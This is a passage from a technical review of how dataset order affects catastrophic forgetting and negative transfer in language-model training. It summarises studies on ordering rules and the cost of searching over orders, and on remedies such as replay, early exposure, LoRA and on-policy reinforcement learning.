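Most of the ordering rules that researchers have tried on language models ignore similarity. The simplest is to train on the most important dataset last, so that no later stage can make the model forget it. After their customer-support tests, Laskar and colleagues recommend this for a critical task but warn that the other tasks may suffer. Going last also doesn't prevent negative transfer, which hurt both mathematics and logic when each came last in Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs.

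Another rule is to train on hard tasks before easy ones. In *GRID*, Tiwari, Pal and colleagues (2025) compared an easy-to-hard order of 15 language tasks with its exact reverse. The easiest tasks were judging whether reviews were positive, and the hardest were reading comprehension and word meaning. They used prompt tuning, training a separate list of vectors for each task. The test questions were not labeled by task, so the model received the vectors from many tasks at once.

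The table shows how forgetting changed when the hard tasks came first. GRID, the paper's own method, merges vectors that seem redundant and restricts answers to valid labels. SHLPT is the similarity-based method of Wu, Jiang and Lian. Progressive Prompts keeps adding vectors.

| Model | GRID | SHLPT | Progressive Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | −9.6 pp | −8.6 pp | +0.9 pp |
| T5-3B | −7.5 pp | −5.9 pp | +1.3 pp |
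| Qwen-3-4B | −12.5 pp | −3.8 pp | +3.0 pp |
| LLaMA-2-7B | −9.1 pp | −2.5 pp | +3.6 pp |

Hard-to-easy order reduced forgetting with two of the methods and increased it with the third. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that this order produces stronger and more stable prompts, but the improvement of over 50% they cite compares GRID with Progressive Prompts, so it does not measure the effect of order. When GRID was tested on five other T5 models, at least one other order caused less forgetting than hard-to-easy on each model.

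With GRID, average accuracy differed by about one point between the two orders, but this measure probably leaves out forgetting altogether. On T5-large, GRID reached 79% average accuracy in the easy-to-hard order, with 39 percentage points of forgetting. If the 79% already included that loss, accuracy would have had to start above 100%.

This experiment is also weak evidence about fine-tuning the model's own weights, because those weights never changed. The forgetting came from vectors that interfered with one another and from answers in the wrong format. One order was the reverse of the other, so every task had the same neighbours in both, and comparing them doesn't show whether neighbouring tasks should be similar. When Tiwari and colleagues used GRID on these four models, a mixed order that separated many of the similar tasks caused more forgetting than one of these orders and less than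 the other.

*The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) combines several of these ideas in an automatic method for language models. The method divides the tasks into groups, each with its own model, then chooses an order within each group. It favours complex tasks early, easy transitions between neighbouring tasks, and a final task that is unlikely to interfere with the earlier ones. It also penalises abrupt changes in complexity. Favouring easy transitions seems to conflict with placing dissimilar tasks next to each other, though an easy transition need not be between similar datasets.

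For reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues' results suggest training first on the domain that keeps answers varied, which in their case was chat. If chat is the target, this contradicts the rule of training on the target last. Another rule, training on the more helpful source last, was unreliable in Siboni and Rostami's tests.

The table lists the purpose of each rule and the largest models in the tests described here.

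| Rule | Purpose | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Most typical dataset last | Low average error at the end | Small image networks |
| Dissimilar neighbours | Low average error or forgetting at the end | Small image networks |
| Similar neighbours | Good performance during training | None; linear theory |
| Target last | Protecting one dataset from forgetting | 8 billion parameters |
| Hard before easy | Less forgetting | 7 billion, with frozen weights |
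| High-entropy domain first | Better learning in later stages | 8 billion, one pair of domains |
| More helpful source last | Performance on a separate target | 8 billion |

If every dataset matters equally, the first two rules have the best theoretical support, provided the datasets require compatible outputs. If one dataset matters most, putting it last is a sensible starting point, but the developer should compare the result with a model trained on that dataset alone. If the sequentially trained model performs much worse, that would suggest negative transfer, and training on the important dataset earlier might work better.

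### What a search over orders costs

With only three or four datasets, a developer can try every order. There are P! orders of P datasets, but orders that begin in the same way can share their first stages. The number of stages to train is then

P!/(P−1)! + P!/(P−2)! + … + P!/0!.

| Datasets | Orders | Training stages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 64 |
| 5 | 120 | 325 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 9,864,100 |

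For three datasets of equal size, a full search over orders takes five times as much compute as training in one order. Using three seeds triples that.

Searching for the best order can raise scores substantially. *TRACE*, the method that protects important weights, averaged 56.5 across all six orders of mathematics, code and medicine, and scored 62.3 with the best one. Some of that lead may be luck, because chance alone would put the highest of six scores about 1.3 standard deviations above their mean, and the best order was 1.5 above it. A developer should therefore repeat the best order with new seeds before relying on it.

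With more datasets, the similarity rules take far less compute. Li and Hiratani's method trains one model on each dataset and tests each model on the other datasets. For five datasets, this takes five training runs and 20 tests, plus four more training stages to complete the chosen sequence. The greedy rule needs only the sequence's five training stages and 14 quick tests along the way.

Another option is to test randomly chosen orders, which requires no theory of dataset similarity. Ten random orders have a 65% chance of including one from the best tenth of all possible orders, and 22 have a 90% chance. With five datasets, testing ten orders takes at most 50 training stages.

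A developer could reduce the compute needed further by searching with a smaller model or shorter stages. But the best order can change with the learning rate, and it differed between the two versions of Nemotron-Cascade.

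## What reduces the damage when the order cannot be changed?

Mixing a little of the old data into each new stage (replay) is the best-tested way to reduce forgetting, and in several experiments 1% to 6% of old data prevented most of it. Developers can also introduce a skill earlier, limit how far the model changes, or use on-policy reinforcement learning. These methods mainly address forgetting. To counter negative transfer, developers can start the new stage from a different checkpoint.

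### Replay

If a share p of the examples in the second stage comes from dataset A, the model minimises

(1 − p) L_B + p L_A.

In the one-weight model, where A and B need different values of the same weight, x then settles at 2p − 1, where p is the share of replay. With 1% replay that is −0.98, close to the −1 that training on B alone would give. A small share works much better when some setting of the weights fits both datasets. Once the model fits B, it can move towards a setting that also fits A without B's loss pushing it back, so even a small gradient from A can be enough. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) similarly describes replay as shifting the point where training converges.

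Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, varied the share of old data when fine-tuning Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-parameter model, on simple equations. He tested the model on language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training (equations : inference) | Share of inference data | Equations correct | Inference correct |
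|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Equations only | 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15:1 | 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 7:1 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 3:1 | 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| Inference only | 100% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

The smallest share of replayed data prevented the collapse. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so a model that scored 16.5% had probably stopped giving usable answers. The experiment is weak evidence on whether replay slows the learning of a new skill, because no run solved more than 12% of the equations. A larger model that Reynolds had trained on more equations solved 90.8%. He used one seed and tested retention only on the task he replayed.

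Larger experiments also support small doses. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning runs on 12 kinds of text, with models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, which closely followed

A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where D is the number of tokens of new text, N is the number of parameters, and the other constants depend on the kind of text. In this formula, replay has the same effect as a larger model. For scientific papers, B is 544, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger, and the first term falls to a quarter. It falls to about a half for Wikipedia and to less than a twentieth for mathematics problems, which differ more from the pretraining text. The 1% dose had almost no effect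 on the best loss the models reached on the new text.

That amount of replay may not suit every case. *Replay on Demand* (2026) reports that more replay reduced forgetting but limited learning of the new domain, and that the best balance depended on the setting. Its method adjusts replay during training, and a single run matched or beat the trade-offs achieved with fixed shares. The choice of examples also matters. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, replay data that covered a wider range of facts led to noticeably less forgetting at the same share. *When to Review* (2026) proposes scheduling each old example separately, since uniform replay uses up training on examples the model has not forgotten.

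If the old data are gone, the model may be able to generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small model on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1,000. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on earlier tasks. But when they sampled old problems from a frozen copy of the model before each stage and mixed them into the new training data, the model lost no accuracy on those tasks.

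They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Given only the marker that begins a text, the model produced passages resembling its pretraining data. On these passages, Marek and colleagues penalised changes in its predictions:

L = L_new + λ · KL(old model‖new model).

This penalty almost eliminated the drop on three tests of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well with another model's public pretraining data, but ordinary next-token training on that data made forgetting worse. The researchers suggest that the ordinary loss made the model learn another kind of text, while the penalty only kept its predictions stable.

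Replay cannot create spare capacity in a model that has none. A model with six million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve its Spanish only by losing English, even with the penalty, while a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without that loss.

If replayed data makes up a share p of the training data, a run needs 1/(1 − p) times as many steps to train on the same amount of new data. A 1% share therefore adds about 1% to the compute, and a 50% share doubles it. Developers can also combine real and generated data for replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of Nemotron 3 Super's original post-training data with answers generated by the unmodified model.

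### Earlier exposure

A model may retain a skill better through later training if its pretraining data already included examples of that skill. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained a 135-million-parameter model on general web text, then on text about music, then on text about chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed music text into the web text. The full music dataset had 300 million tokens, about 3% of pretraining.

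In the second stage, every model was trained on music until its loss stopped improving, and all reached nearly the same loss. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it, a difference that a test at the end of the second stage would not have shown.

The extra exposure could have explained the benefit, so Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which every model saw each music example once. Saving all the music for the second stage gave the lowest music loss immediately afterwards, but splitting it between pretraining and the second stage gave better retention after training on chemistry. The researchers plot these results without giving numbers.

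One explanation for why early exposure to a subject reduces later forgetting comes from a two-layer linear network. Each feature passes through two weights in a row, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. If both are zero, neither can start to grow. Web text doesn't activate music-specific features, so a model pretrained only on web text has to learn music by changing features it shares with other subjects, and chemistry training then overwrites them. Including a little music in pretraining lets the music-specific features develop, and chemistry training doesn't change those. Real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so the separation is probably less complete in them.

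Results were similar in most tests of one-billion-parameter models, but early exposure did not noticeably help one model retain an older instruction set while it learned about music, though it did help with a newer set. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2, a public seven-billion-parameter model, on chemistry. It forgot about a quarter as much on examples that had been familiar to the base model as on unfamiliar ones. They matched the two groups by loss just before the chemistry stage, but familiar examples may differ in other ways.

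*Mix Early, Forget Less*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports the same benefit when relevant data made up a few per cent of pretraining. Dropout and replay during the second stage increased that benefit. In Feng and colleagues' tests on billion-parameter models, replaying web text during that stage preserved general ability but did little to help the models retain the new skill.

The main drawback is that the developer has to control pretraining and know in advance which skills will need protection. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can't change its original pretraining, and these experiments did not test whether mixing data into an earlier fine-tuning stage would work as well.

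### Limits on how far the model changes

Lowering the learning rate can reduce forgetting without using any old data. Marek and colleagues trained English models on Spanish until they reached the same Spanish loss, and the models trained at lower rates forgot less English. But at low rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach that loss, and eventually lowering it further didn't help. With replay, the models could train at a high rate without much forgetting.

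Another approach penalises changes to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds

λ/2 · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

to the new loss. F_i is the Fisher information of weight i on the old data, so the penalty is largest for weights that matter most to earlier tasks. A simpler version penalises the total absolute change in the weights.

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) compared that simpler penalty with LoRA and their own method. They trained Llama3-8B separately on RTE, a language-inference task, and on Winogrande, where the model must identify what an ambiguous word refers to. The general scores are averages across four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

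| Method | RTE | General after RTE | Winogrande | General after Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 81.9 | 62.0 | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| All weights | 89.0 | 14.0 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Penalty on total change | 84.3 | 56.2 | 73.7 | 59.0 |
| LoRA | 86.6 | 62.0 | 81.0 | 61.4 |
| Pruned changes | 89.7 | 62.4 | 82.4 | 61.8 |

The penalty lowered the score on the new task by 5 to 8 points, while LoRA lowered it by 1 to 2 and caused almost no forgetting. Training all the weights reduced the programming score to zero, possibly because the model stopped answering in the required form.

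Huang and colleagues' own method trains all the weights and then undoes most of the changes. It scores a change ΔW to a weight W as

|ΔW| − average|W| · |ΔW|/|W|,

and keeps only the highest-scoring changes. A change of 0.01 scores +0.005 if the original weight was twice the average size, but −0.01 if it was half the average. The method therefore favours large changes to weights that were already large. It takes little compute and no old data.

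Other experiments are less favourable to LoRA. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Feng and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning generally balanced learning and retention better than LoRA in their 135-million-parameter models. LoRA may protect larger models better, but the experiments also used different datasets and training settings. In the customer-support tests described earlier, LoRA reduced but did not prevent forgetting in an eight-billion-parameter model.

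### On-policy reinforcement learning

Training on the model's own answers tends to change the model less than training on answers written by someone else. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, gives correct wording X 30% of the time and correct wording Y 10% of the time. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers but keeps the ratio between X and Y, their probabilities become 75% and 25%. Supervised training on Y alone would push Y towards 100%. The KL divergence from the new probabilities to the old ones is log 2.5, or 0.92, with reinforcement learning and approaches log 10, or 2.30, with supervised training.

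*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, among all distributions that are always correct, the first result is the closest to the old model by this measure. It also proves that reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-correct policy under idealised conditions, which ordinary neural networks don't generally meet.

The experiments used a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model, trained to pick up a can. They covered dozens of settings for each method, which made it possible to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on other benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

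Models forgot more the further their predictions on the new task moved from the original model's. This shift, measured as KL divergence, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, three measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%, which may be why limiting weight change is an imperfect remedy.

The benefit came from the answers used in training. A simpler method, training only on the model's own correct answers, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. In the image network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that kept the model as close as possible to its starting point. A developer doing supervised fine-tuning could therefore sample answers from the current model and train only on the correct ones.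 This takes extra compute, and it works only if the model already answers correctly some of the time.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found very little forgetting in robot models that learned a series of manipulation tasks. They used reinforcement learning with LoRA and took no special measures against forgetting. Across three benchmarks, the average loss on earlier tasks was at most 1 percentage point, and three other task orders on one benchmark gave final success rates within 1.4 points of the original order's. On that benchmark, they also removed each main ingredient in turn:

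| Training | Final success | Forgetting | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 pp | 57.1% |
| Supervised instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 pp | 1.1% |
| Small model | 13.1% | 11.4 pp | 0.0% |
| All weights instead of LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 pp | 0.0% |

Reinforcement learning alone was not enough. Limited rank doesn't fully explain LoRA's benefit. A LoRA run with rank 512 lost only 0.6 percentage points, even though its changes had about the same average rank as those from full training. Its changes were about a tenth as large in total.

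There was so little forgetting to prevent that most remedies mainly slowed learning. Elastic weight consolidation reached 66.1% on this benchmark, and lowering the learning rate for some layers gave 69.9%. Replaying expert demonstrations reached 80.2%, close to plain sequential training. Pooled training did better, at 85.8%, but in further tests Hu and colleagues could close such gaps by training longer on the weakest task.

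Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, an image-and-text model, on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts in turn. They chose recent datasets that the model was less likely to have seen in pretraining. GRPO and GSPO are two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

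| Method | Average just after each stage | Final average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all weights | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 pp |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 pp |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 pp |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 pp |
| GSPO with protected weights | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 pp |

Models still forgot less with reinforcement learning than with supervised training, but they forgot a lot. The results may differ from Hu and colleagues' partly because these five tasks need different kinds of answer, such as a list of directions or a number, while the robots in Hu and colleagues' study used the same kinds of movement throughout.

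The KL penalty in the table keeps predictions stable on the current task. It helped this model somewhat, but across three model sizes it consistently reduced learning without reliably improving the final score. Luo and colleagues prove that stable predictions on the old task would limit forgetting there:

loss of average reward ≤ R √(H · KL_old / 2),

where R is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL_old is the average divergence per token on old inputs. With rewards from 0 to 1 and 100-token answers, a divergence of 0.0002 limits the loss to 0.1. Divergence on the new task can stand in for KL_old only if the two tasks are similar enough, so the relationship in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments may not hold for very different tasks.

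The last method in the table needs no old data. After each stage, it identifies the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final average of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

On-policy training can also cause forgetting within a single dataset. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that models lost the ability to solve some problems they had mastered, even when training drew problems at random from a fixed set. Once every sampled answer to a problem is correct, that problem no longer contributes to training, so updates from other problems can gradually undo what the model learned.

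### Choosing another checkpoint

Replay alone does not solve negative transfer, because it preserves what the model learned from the source even when that learning causes the harm. In the earlier two-weight example, replaying the source would keep the second weight at the value that was wrong for B.

A developer who has saved earlier checkpoints can start the new stage from one that suits it better. *Towards Robust and Efficient Continual Language Learning* tested this with T5 on sequences of three tasks. A classifier predicted whether each saved checkpoint would help with the third task, using the checkpoint's score on that task before training, gradient similarity and other features. If no checkpoint looked helpful, training started from the original pretrained model.

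The table shows how much faster the loss on the third task fell than when training started from the original model, as a percentage of the greatest possible improvement. Each figure is a median over 16 sequences. The last column uses the best starting point found in hindsight.

| First source, second source | Latest checkpoint | Chosen checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, helpful | 42.7 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
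| Helpful, harmful | −2.4 | 11.8 | 13.9 |
| Harmful, helpful | 12.0 | 11.8 | 15.5 |
| Harmful, harmful | −24.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Selection helped most when the latest source was harmful. The score gives extra weight to early training, so some of the harm that selection avoided may have been slow learning that more steps would have fixed. The classifier also had to be trained on measured transfer between other pairs of tasks. A developer with only a few checkpoints could run a short trial from each one instead.

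Going back to an earlier checkpoint discards what the model learned in later stages. A developer who also needs those skills must keep separate models, merge their weights or repeat the skipped training. Checkpoint selection therefore suits a developer who cares mainly about the new task.

Replaying general data can still improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the new data as much as increasing the amount of new data by a factor of 1.09 to 1.87. In 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. The gain was largest when the target data had been rare in pretraining.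 But these tests replayed broad, general data and did not include a harmful source, so they don't show that replay can undo negative transfer.
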